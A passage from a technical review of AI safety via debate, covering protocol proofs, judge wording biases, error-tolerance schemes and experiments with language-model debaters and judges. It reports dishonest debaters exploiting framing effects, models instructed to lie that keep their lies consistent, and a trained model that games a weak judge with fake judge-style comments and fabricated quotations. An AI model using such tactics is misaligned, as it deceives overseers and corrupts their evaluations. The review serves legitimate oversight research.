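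Alice needs only one robust way to argue for her claim, and the rules encourage her to look for one, or to exaggerate if she can't find it. Suppose that 50 papers support her but she says 66 do, lying about 16. Bob picks one of the lies with probability 16/66, and if Alice defends it as well as the rules allow, he may have only a 1 in 16 chance of catching her over the remaining two splits. She would then lose one debate in 66, whereas she would lose every debate if she told the truth. The judge would reach the right verdict, but training would reward her for 16 false statements. If Bob recognised one of the false answers, he could pick it directly and improve his chances.

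### Completeness and soundness

Completeness holds for claims where, at every level, Alice can find the sub-claims, answer them all correctly and keep the sensitivity at or below ρ. An honest Alice then wins every debate, whatever Bob does. She doesn't have to work through the whole argument in advance, because she answers only the sub-claims of the claim under discussion. With three successive splits into 99 sub-claims, she answers 297 of the roughly 980,000 sub-claims in the full argument.

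Soundness does not depend on any of these conditions. If Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, however she plays. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a liar may win a single debate 63 times in 64, so the debate must be repeated to meet the usual definition of soundness. Since an honest Alice never loses, the designer can reject her claim after a single loss. A liar's chance of surviving falls below one half after 45 debates.

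This way of repeating debates does not allow for honest mistakes. If Alice answers 1 percent of the final sub-claims wrongly, she has an 85 percent chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. A designer could tolerate a few losses and compare her loss rate with the liar's minimum of 1.6 percent, but would need about 4,300 debates to tell the two rates apart with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either direction.

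Alice can also lose a debate because of a mistake that doesn't affect her conclusion. If she says that 66 papers support her and one of them doesn't, she still has a comfortable majority. But the completeness guarantee no longer applies to her, and if Bob knows which paper it is, he can make her defend it.

### What changed from prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses which sub-claim to debate further. In the new protocol, Bob chooses one at random after Alice has committed to an answer for every sub-claim. This change strengthens the guarantees in two ways.

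Prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's average reward over many questions. She could be wrong about a particular contract or research paper without being penalized on that question. Li and colleagues' limit applies to each question separately, so if Alice lies about one contract, repeated debates about that contract will probably expose her. Their protocol, which Brown-Cohen helped design, shows that an average-case analysis isn't necessary, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator debate paper that they believed it was.

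Bob's best strategy also no longer depends on Alice's. In prover-estimator debate, he has to learn probabilities that suit how a particular Alice argues. Here he uses the same calculation and the same random choice against every opponent, and an ordinary program could do both. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, but for Alice this holds only when she knows a robust argument, as the example of the 50 papers shows.

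Bob can also need much less computation. The bound on the size of his circuit in prover-estimator debate contains the factor 2^(3*q*), a 90-digit number when a split has 99 sub-claims. Under the new protocol with a majority rule, he only has to count the "true" answers and do one division. An irregular aggregation rule could make his calculation much harder, since 99 sub-claims have more than 10^29 possible combinations, and each combination could be a sensitive block.

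The two protocols handle the same class of problems, because the stability that prover-estimator debate requires is the same quantity as fractional block sensitivity. In both, the reward gap between honesty and lying shrinks by a factor of about ρ with each extra split.

### Why no protocol can ask far fewer questions

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask questions. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. They give it the complete tree of sub-claims, let it communicate with Alice without limit, and let it choose each question after seeing the previous answers. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any checker that asks at most *m* questions, there is another set of human answers that reverses the truth of the main claim but changes the checker's chance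 of accepting it by at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

The proof hides the change where the checker seldom looks:

1. Take the best packing of sensitive blocks for the tree as a whole, using only the sub-claims at the bottom. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so its total weight is at least ρ^*d*.
2. Draw one block at random, in proportion to the weights. No sub-claim carries a weight above 1, so any particular sub-claim is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ^*d*.
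3. On average, at most *m*/ρ^*d* of the checker's questions fall inside the block, so there must be at least one block that attracts no more than this average.
4. Reverse the human answers in that block. If Alice argues in the same way as before, the checker notices no difference unless it asks about something in the block.

A checker that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones at most 5 percent of the time needs at least 0.95 × ρ^*d* questions. In the example with 66 of 99 papers and three splits, that is 56 questions, about a third of what the protocol uses. When all 99 sub-claims must hold at each level, the checker has to ask about 922,000 of the 970,299 possible questions. *How to Avoid Debate* describes the same obstacle for protocols with only one AI system, where a checker has to verify every answer from a black box if the result depends on all of them.

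The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks at most one question but Bob works through the whole argument. If the argument has three levels of splitting, with 99 sub-claims per split, Bob works through almost a million sub-claims.

The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If 99 sub-claims came down to the same question, one answer would settle them all. It also assumes that human judgement is a black box, so Bob can learn nothing about an answer without asking for it. A real debater might recognise a doubtful sub-claim at a glance, and Li and colleagues hope a future protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

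Another way past the bound would be to use known structure in the judge's answers. *How to Avoid Debate* gives a protocol in which the checker needs to query the black box only once, provided the box's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. A database can be rewritten in this form. The protocol is secure only against cheaters with limited computing power. Classical proof methods go further by using the full description of a computation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

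## Judges whose own answers are inconsistent

The proofs for the last two protocols treat the human judge's answers as fixed. Li and colleagues represent human judgement as a function that gives one yes or no to each question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do the same in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate. But two wordings of the same claim count as separate questions, and people may accept one and reject the other.

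Charlie Steiner raised this problem in June 2025, in a comment on the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced prover-estimator debate. Suppose people always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding claims as probable. Alice, the prover, writes the sub-claims and picks the one the human will judge, so she controls the tone. Steiner thought that Bob, the estimator, couldn't defend himself by predicting the human's answer, because Alice could still arrange the debate so that Bob had to disagree either with the human or with his own earlier estimate.

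### Two wordings of one claim

The protocol's reward formula shows how much Bob loses. Suppose the stakes grow fourfold each round (ρ = 4) and Alice splits the claim only once. The main claim is that a certain operation is safe enough to recommend. Alice replaces it with a single sub-claim that means the same, and she has two wordings to choose from:

- "An operation that 90 of 100 patients survive is safe enough to recommend."
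- "An operation that kills 10 of 100 patients is safe enough to recommend."

The human says yes to the first wording and no to the second. Alice waits for Bob's probability for the main claim. If it is 50 percent or more, she says "too high" and uses the second wording. If it is lower, she says "too low" and uses the first.

Bob now sees the wording and gives the sub-claim a probability. He loses a quarter of the distance between his two numbers, plus the full distance between his second number and the human's answer. He therefore loses least by setting his second number equal to the human's answer.

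| Bob's first number | Human's answer to the wording Alice picks | Loss if Bob moves to that answer | Loss if he keeps his first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | No | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80 percent | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50 percent | No | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 20 percent | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 percent | Yes | 0.25 | 1 |

If his first number is *p*, he loses at least max(*p*, 1 − *p*)/4. His best choice is to start at 50 percent and lose 0.125, even if he knows whether the operation is safe. Whichever answer Alice gave, she also collects half the opening reward of 1/16 on average, so her total is 5/32, or about 0.156.

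The protocol guarantees an honest prover only 1/16. Alice earns 5/32, two and a half times as much, whether her claims are true or false. Developers might notice that average, because no prover should be able to earn much more than 1/16 against a well-trained Bob. Her cheating would be harder to spot if it worked less often. Suppose Alice answers every question wrongly and finds a pair of wordings like this in two debates out of five. If Bob gives her nothing in the other three, she averages exactly 1/16, the same as an honest prover.

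The rule that a separate copy of Alice supplies the evidence in the last round doesn't prevent this, because Alice still words the sub-claim. The soundness proof assumes that correct answers to the sub-claims always give the correct answer to the claim above them. That assumption fails here because the result depends on the wording, which Alice picks after seeing Bob's forecast. The outcome therefore depends on the forecast, as in Dawid's counterexample, and randomising can't protect Bob because Alice sees his number before she chooses the wording.

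### How large the gap has to be

People rarely split this cleanly. Suppose a randomly chosen judge accepts one wording with probability *a* and the other with a lower probability *b*. Bob's best first number is halfway between *a* and *b*, and he loses (*a* − *b*)/(2ρ) on average.

This loss stays the same however many times Alice splits the claim. She can say "about right" in the early rounds and save her choice of wording for the last split, where the stake is always 1/ρ. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with every split, so deeper debates are easier to exploit. With ρ = 4:

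| Splits | Honest prover's guaranteed reward | Gap between wordings at which Alice's bets earn as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 50 points |
| 2 | 1/64 | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 1/256 | about 3 points |

Psychologists and pollsters have found gaps well above the last two figures. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group read how many of 100 patients would be alive after treatment, after one year and after five years, and another group read the same figures as deaths. Eighteen percent of the first group chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of the second. The wording affected doctors at least as much as other people. A gap of 26 points would earn Alice 0.0325 per debate, about twice the honest reward with two splits.

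Choosing a treatment is partly a matter of taste, but opinion polls show similar gaps on yes-or-no questions. In a comparison that Donald Rugg published in 1941, pollsters asked some Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy and others whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54 percent of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 75 percent of the second would not allow them. Wording also affects what people believe. Benjamin Hilbig reported in 2009 that people found a statistic more believable when it was worded negatively than when it was given in an equivalent positive form. That is the opposite of the bias Steiner imagined, so designers would have to measure the direction of a bias rather than assume it.

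AI judges have the same weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports on two that always gave the same verdict when asked the same question again. When the testers changed the emotional tone, one judge kept its verdict only 63 percent of the time and the other 61 percent. Making the text longer didn't change either judge's verdicts. Repeating a question word for word would therefore have missed the problem, and a judge that passes one rewording test may still fail another.

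A trained Alice would also look for the pairs with the largest gaps. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimisation will concentrate an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Debaters can exploit wording even without this training. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on factual questions where a strong AI judge had chosen the wrong answer. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer.

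### Irving's reply

Geoffrey Irving replied to Steiner in the same thread, describing debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation that would otherwise consult people on every branch of the argument. On this view, the full computation has to be safe, even after small changes to it, and training by debate has to produce one of these safe versions. Biased human answers can break the first condition, however well the training works.

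Irving called this a big issue. He was especially worried about developers who plan to use such methods to supervise AI systems doing safety research, because people love to believe that a new safety scheme will work. He also thought that a better protocol might tolerate some kinds of human error.

Both conditions fail in the operation example, and changing the order of moves repairs only one of them. If Alice has to choose her wording before Bob gives his first number, Bob can predict the human's answer from the start and stick to it. He then loses nothing on the bets, and Alice no longer gains the extra 0.125. But if the operation is unsafe, she can still claim that it is safe and choose the wording that people accept. Bob has to answer 100 percent, because that is what the human will say, and Alice gets the full 1/16 for a false claim.

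The debate with a sensitivity check has only this second problem, since Bob gives no probabilities there. Alice can word every sub-claim so that the judge answers her way, which wins her every debate. The aggregation rule can reject a split that doesn't settle the claim, but it has no reason to reject one whose sub-claims are accurately reworded.

### Errors a protocol can absorb

A month before Steiner's comment, Irving (2025) asked in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* how much human error a debate could tolerate. Random errors are the easiest to handle, because a computation that asks enough questions can average them out. If designers know which questions people get wrong, they may be able to deal with those separately. Irving focused on the case where designers don't know which questions these are, and assumed that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions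 wrongly.

His remedy gives Bob a limited power to overrule the human. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions, and he answers the marked questions himself. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of that size.

This would stop the trick with the two wordings. If the operation is unsafe, Bob marks the wording that people wrongly accept and changes its answer to no. Both wordings then get the same answer, and Bob can safely start at 0 percent.

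But a dishonest Bob can use the same power against a true claim. If a claim needs support from at least 50 of 99 papers and Bob may overrule 10 percent of the answers about them, he can reverse nine. An honest Alice therefore needs at least 59 supporting papers to win. With 66 she keeps 57, but with 55 she keeps only 46 and loses.

The result also depends on which questions count towards the limit. If the 99 papers are among a million questions people might be asked, a limit of 1 percent lets Bob overrule 10,000 answers, including all 99. To guarantee that Alice keeps her majority of 66, the limit would have to be at most 16 answers in the million. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, made a similar point with questions about whether computer programs ever stop. The answers relevant to any one program are such a tiny share of the total that Bob could overrule them all.

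Designers could instead count only the questions that come up in debates, which they can identify by watching the trained debaters. But they would have to assume that people answer nearly all of those questions correctly, even though dishonest debaters gain by steering towards the ones people get wrong. As Irving pointed out, people could be reliable on the questions they normally meet and still get most of the debaters' strange questions wrong.

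Wei Dai also asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check against. Irving suggested two ways. When a team with more time and expertise can give better answers, comparing the judges' answers with theirs gives a rough estimate of the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop being useful, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second method "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what keeps the debates useful and not by how often people are wrong.

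Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the theory needed a much richer model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or out of their depth, and many of these mistakes are close to random. Manipulation instead produces errors that all point in the same direction. A single number ε does not distinguish between the two kinds.

Bob's marking rule would be far too long to write down, so Irving borrowed the idea behind cross-examination:

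1. Before the debate, the system saves a copy of Bob, whom Irving calls Cliff.
2. Whenever a question for the human comes up, the system asks Cliff whether to overrule the answer, then resets him, so that he always decides from the same state.
3. The judge samples ordinary questions to check that Cliff doesn't overrule too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate as usual, and Bob writes the answer whenever Cliff has overruled the human.

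Cliff has to predict which answers people will get wrong, which could be very hard. Building him up gradually during the debate might help, but different parts of an argument can lead to the same question, and Irving didn't know how to divide the limit between them. Irving was also unsure what the method guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Asking in several wordings

A simpler remedy is to choose the wording at random after Alice has written her sub-claim. In the operation example, the human then says yes half the time. Bob can answer 50 percent in both rounds and lose nothing on average, so the trick stops working. But Alice earns 1/32 whether she tells the truth or lies, so the protocol gives her no reason to prefer the truth.

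Taking the majority answer over many wordings works better than using one random wording when most wordings lead people to the right answer. Suppose people accept a true claim in eight wordings out of ten. If the protocol uses a random wording, Bob should give the claim 80 percent, and an honest Alice earns 0.05. If it uses the majority answer, he should give it 100 percent, and she earns the full 0.0625. Alice must not write the wordings herself, or she will give them all the same slant.

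Majority voting helps much less when judges' errors are correlated. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that the correlations between AI judges' errors are typically between 0.3 and 0.7. At those levels, a panel of ten judges is equivalent to only 1.4 to 2.7 independent judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well AI models judge whether answers are correct, using all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from five models. The best panel was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

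Voting may help human judges more than AI judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call winning by exploiting a judge's errors "judge hacking" and suggest varied juries as a defence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested the idea. When votes were weighted by confidence, human groups were right 45.8 percent of the time before a debate and 65.3 percent after it. When the experimenters gave most members of a panel of identical AI judges a false belief, the panel kept it, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

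A protocol could also let Bob challenge the judge's consistency. He would propose a second wording, and a copy of Alice that hadn't seen the debate would say whether it meant the same as Alice's wording. If the copy said yes, the human would see both wordings side by side. A person who reads both that 90 of 100 patients survive and that 10 of 100 die can hardly accept one description and reject the other. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B became almost consistent when it received all its questions in one message.

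People can disagree about whether two wordings mean the same thing, as with the iceberg's "displacement", and a dishonest Bob could search for confusing versions of a true claim. Each challenge would therefore need a penalty or a limit, rather like Irving's ε. The forum proposal *Can we trust the judge?* would have a third AI system flag sub-claims that seem likely to exploit human bias.

Comparing a judge's answers across wordings can't expose a mistake the judge makes in all of them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight. A mistaken belief can produce many wrong answers that are consistent with each other. For instance, someone who thinks no aircraft has ever flown faster than sound is more likely to accept that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, when in fact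 it banned such flights.

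## Experiments with language-model debaters and judges

Most experiments on debate between language models measure whether the judge reaches the right answer. Few record whether a debater contradicted itself or whether anyone noticed.

### Debaters who must keep to one line

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, one defending a true statement about a little-known development in science or technology and the other a false one. Each debater had to keep all its arguments consistent with a general position on the topic. For example, the debater who claimed that the United States had only researched supersonic passenger flight had to argue as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. The researchers feared that two truthful models would otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different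 words.

The researchers collected 507 judgments from people across five conditions. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison condition called consultancy, where a single AI adviser argues unopposed for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The debate group started ten points lower, so part of its gain may be luck, but it finished about nine points higher.

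The debates helped AI judges much less. The researchers tested eight models that score below the debaters on standard benchmarks. Without planted beliefs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent.

The consultant had to keep to one line too, so the comparison with consultancy cannot show whether the consistency rule helped anyone.

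In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, assessed claims about the disease. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either copy in each round. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancy sessions.

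Judges could question the consultant as well, so the chance to ask questions doesn't explain the difference. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent of them kept the right answer. An opponent can reduce such errors just by arguing for the other side, without exposing a contradiction. Rahman and colleagues measured accuracy, changes of belief and confidence, none of which shows whether a question ever exposed an inconsistency.

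### Where the benefit comes from

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge without a debate, according to Google DeepMind's review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found cases where debate helps even though the judge sees everything. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic that is free to agree comments on the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the first model defends its own solution and there is no critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and scored judges with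 equal weight on recognising right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
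| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's comments instead of testing them. With only five pairs, the pattern is suggestive at best.

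Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening message. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict as it had with rebuttals in 94 to 99 percent of cases. A debater that speaks only once cannot change its story later, so very little of the gain can have come from catching debaters that did. The critic could still show that the solution conflicted with the problem, for instance by giving an input on which the program fails, and the judge can check that directly.

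### How often models contradict themselves

The clearest counts come from models instructed to lie. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) took questions that a model normally answered correctly, told the model to deceive, and asked a follow-up question after each lie. The table shows how many lies were followed by a second deceptive answer that was consistent with the first.

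| Model | Where the instruction to deceive was | Lies on the first question | Still deceptive on the follow-up | Deceptive and consistent | Share of lies that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | User's message | 244 | 198 | 173 | 71% |
| o1 | System prompt | 383 | 349 | 263 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | System prompt | 309 | 226 | 198 | 64% |
| o1-preview | User's message | 178 | 83 | 50 | 28% |
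| Gemini | User's message | 544 | 39 | 23 | 4% |

One follow-up question therefore broke between 29 and 96 percent of the lies. These models are old and were not rewarded for maintaining their lies, so a debater trained in deception could do much better. The figures also cover only lies. If the same models contradicted 30 percent of their true answers under questioning, a contradiction would not indicate whether o1 or GPT-4o was lying.

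Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tested whether 16 models would contradict themselves without being asked to lie. They gave each model a list of invented people and who could contact whom, with the rule that messages can pass along a chain. If a long chain was missing one link, a model might answer that the first person could reach the last, then correctly answer that nobody could cross the short stretch with the gap. They scored each model by the probability that it got the long question wrong and the related short one right in the same conversation, averaged over two opposite phrasings. For most models, this score rose as the chains got longer.

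Wu and colleagues treat the model's answer on a short chain as its belief and its answer on a long chain as what it chose to say, but they acknowledge that ordinary failure can look the same. A model that always gets short chains right and guesses at random on long ones would score 0.5 without any intention to deceive. They therefore call the behaviour deception only if the model also consistently favours one kind of wrong answer. This ambiguity is a problem for debate protocols, because an honest debater would contradict itself in the same way on a question that was too hard for it.

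Some false answers never produce a contradiction. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats each time it answers the same question. Asking more copies of the same model can't expose these errors, but asking a different model might. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time.

Models can also contradict themselves after starting with the truth. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five facts: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They held five conversations for each model and fact, 400 in all, with 20 challenges in each conversation.

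None of the challenges offered evidence against the fact. Some appealed to friendship or trust. Others got the model to grant a general point, such as that its convictions are only products of its training data, and then argued that it couldn't be sure about the Moon landings. The October models typically gave in after three to eight turns, either by accepting the falsehood or by declining to say which side was right. Some of the February models resisted appeals to friendship and rejected the premises behind the supposed contradictions, but the researchers still found a way to make every model give in.

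The models could have stayed consistent throughout by granting that they had no way to verify the Moon landings while maintaining, as most people would, that the landings happened. None of them replied this way at the point where they gave in. An honest debater can thus lose to an opponent who collects harmless-sounding concessions, even when none of those concessions implies anything false.

It is less clear how often this happens. Sokol and colleagues marked a challenge as successful if it worked in at least one of five runs, so a challenge that works one time in ten would have a 41 percent chance of being marked successful. The models also lost nothing by giving in, whereas a debater who concedes a true claim loses the debate.

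Separate copies of a model can disagree even when neither has a reason to lie about the topic. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) asked debaters how likely they were to win. When a model debated a copy of itself, both copies put their own chances above 50 percent in 95 percent of debates. They still did so in 62 percent of debates when the prompt mentioned that the chance was 50 percent. Arguing different sides evidently affected their estimates.

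Free-form questioning may find more contradictions than a fixed list of follow-ups. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) has one model read another's explanation of an answer and write its own follow-up questions to look for inconsistencies. The paper uses these inconsistencies to measure how good the explanation is, but acknowledges that they can't prove the explanation misrepresents how the explaining model reached its answer.

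### Whether judges notice

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Only nine of the 242 written explanations they analysed rested mainly on a contradiction. The nine judges who wrote them all picked the culprit, but they had all read the easiest of the four stories. Two thirds of the other judges who explained their verdict on that story were also right.

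These contradictions were in the story or the suspects' testimony, not between a debater's own claims. The debaters could interpret facts from the story but not invent any, so they had few occasions to contradict themselves. Judges who looked for inconsistencies may still have been harder to manipulate. In some debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by padding them or adding jargon. Judges who cited a contradiction chose the side with the rewritten arguments in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for other judges.

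A judge who values consistency can also be misled by it. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral model judged whether individual texts were deceptive. When it mistook a deceptive text for a truthful one, consistency and coherence were among its most common reasons.

Training adds another problem, because debaters learn what a particular judge will believe. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved each problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. Without Bob, Alice learned to get wrong answers accepted, often by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. With Bob, her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, up from 72.6 percent without him, and held up much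 better as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

Bob's methods were often dishonest. In one version, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then regularly made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see her solution. This is a serious weakness for any protocol that punishes contradictions, because a debater can fake one by misquoting the opponent. A program that checks every quotation against the transcript would stop made-up quotations, but not subtler misrepresentation.

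### Turn order and scoring

When debaters alternate, the second speaker can adapt its message to the first's, which neither can do when they write at the same time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous turns, citing evidence from *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) that alternating turns can favour the second speaker. The researchers also showed every debate in both orders, which balances out any remaining advantage on average but doesn't remove it from a single verdict.

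Liu and colleagues found the opposite bias with alternating turns. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Either way, about 60 percent chose whoever had spoken first. But each story used only one order, so the two orders were compared on different pairs of stories, and an unusually convincing innocent suspect would have had the same effect.

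Who speaks last matters more when a debater may be bluffing. In the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Bob normally spoke last. With the weakened judge, giving Alice a rebuttal made the verdicts more accurate and brought her accuracy almost up to the level she reached with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference in preliminary tests. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their critics. Those critics mostly erred by failing to object to wrong answers, not by making false accusations that a rebuttal could answer.

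The judges in these debates could read everything the debaters said to each other, whereas the judges in OpenAI's 2019 experiments decided who had won the last round. A judge who reads only the last round can't notice that it conflicts with an earlier one unless a debater points this out. None of the studies compares the two ways of judging on the same debates.

The judge's instructions also matter. Kenton and colleagues told their judges to decide only whether Alice's final answer was correct, so Bob gained little by exposing a contradiction in her reasoning if her answer was right. *The Confident Liar* (2026) describes a harsher rule. An AI evaluator gives a debater's response up to three points for each of three qualities, but the total drops to zero if the response contains a major contradiction. Invented evidence and incoherent writing trigger the same penalty, so a zero doesn't show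 which fault caused it.

### How to isolate contradiction

Together, these experiments give fairly good evidence that debate can help judges, but almost no evidence that contradictions are the reason. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) notes that most work on debate between language models still evaluates the outcome, and that less of it tracks how claims develop from turn to turn.

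A direct test could borrow the method of Liu and colleagues, who rewrote only one side's arguments. An experimenter would start with debates in which one debater contradicts itself, then make a second version of each by editing one of the conflicting statements so that they agree. Different judges would read the two versions. In half the debates, the honest debater should be the one that contradicts itself, to show whether judges penalize an honest debater's contradiction as heavily as a dishonest debater's.

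This would need far fewer judgments than comparing whole protocols. Suppose a contradiction lowers a debater's chance of winning by 20 points, from 60 to 40 percent. About 100 judgments of each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If liars contradict themselves in 30 percent of debates and honest debaters in 10 percent, exposing liars' contradictions would raise the judges' overall accuracy by about 6 points and exposing honest debaters' contradictions would lower it by about 2, for a net gain of about 4 points. Detecting that gain by comparing debates with and without cross-examination would take roughly 2,300 judgments in each group.

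The experimenter would also have to measure those two rates by asking honest and lying debaters the same questions in separate contexts, and repeat the measurement during training. Kenton and colleagues told some of their models to give wrong answers, and training soon made them ignore the instruction. The contradictions of a model told to lie by a prompt may be poor evidence about those of a model that has learned to lie because lying wins.
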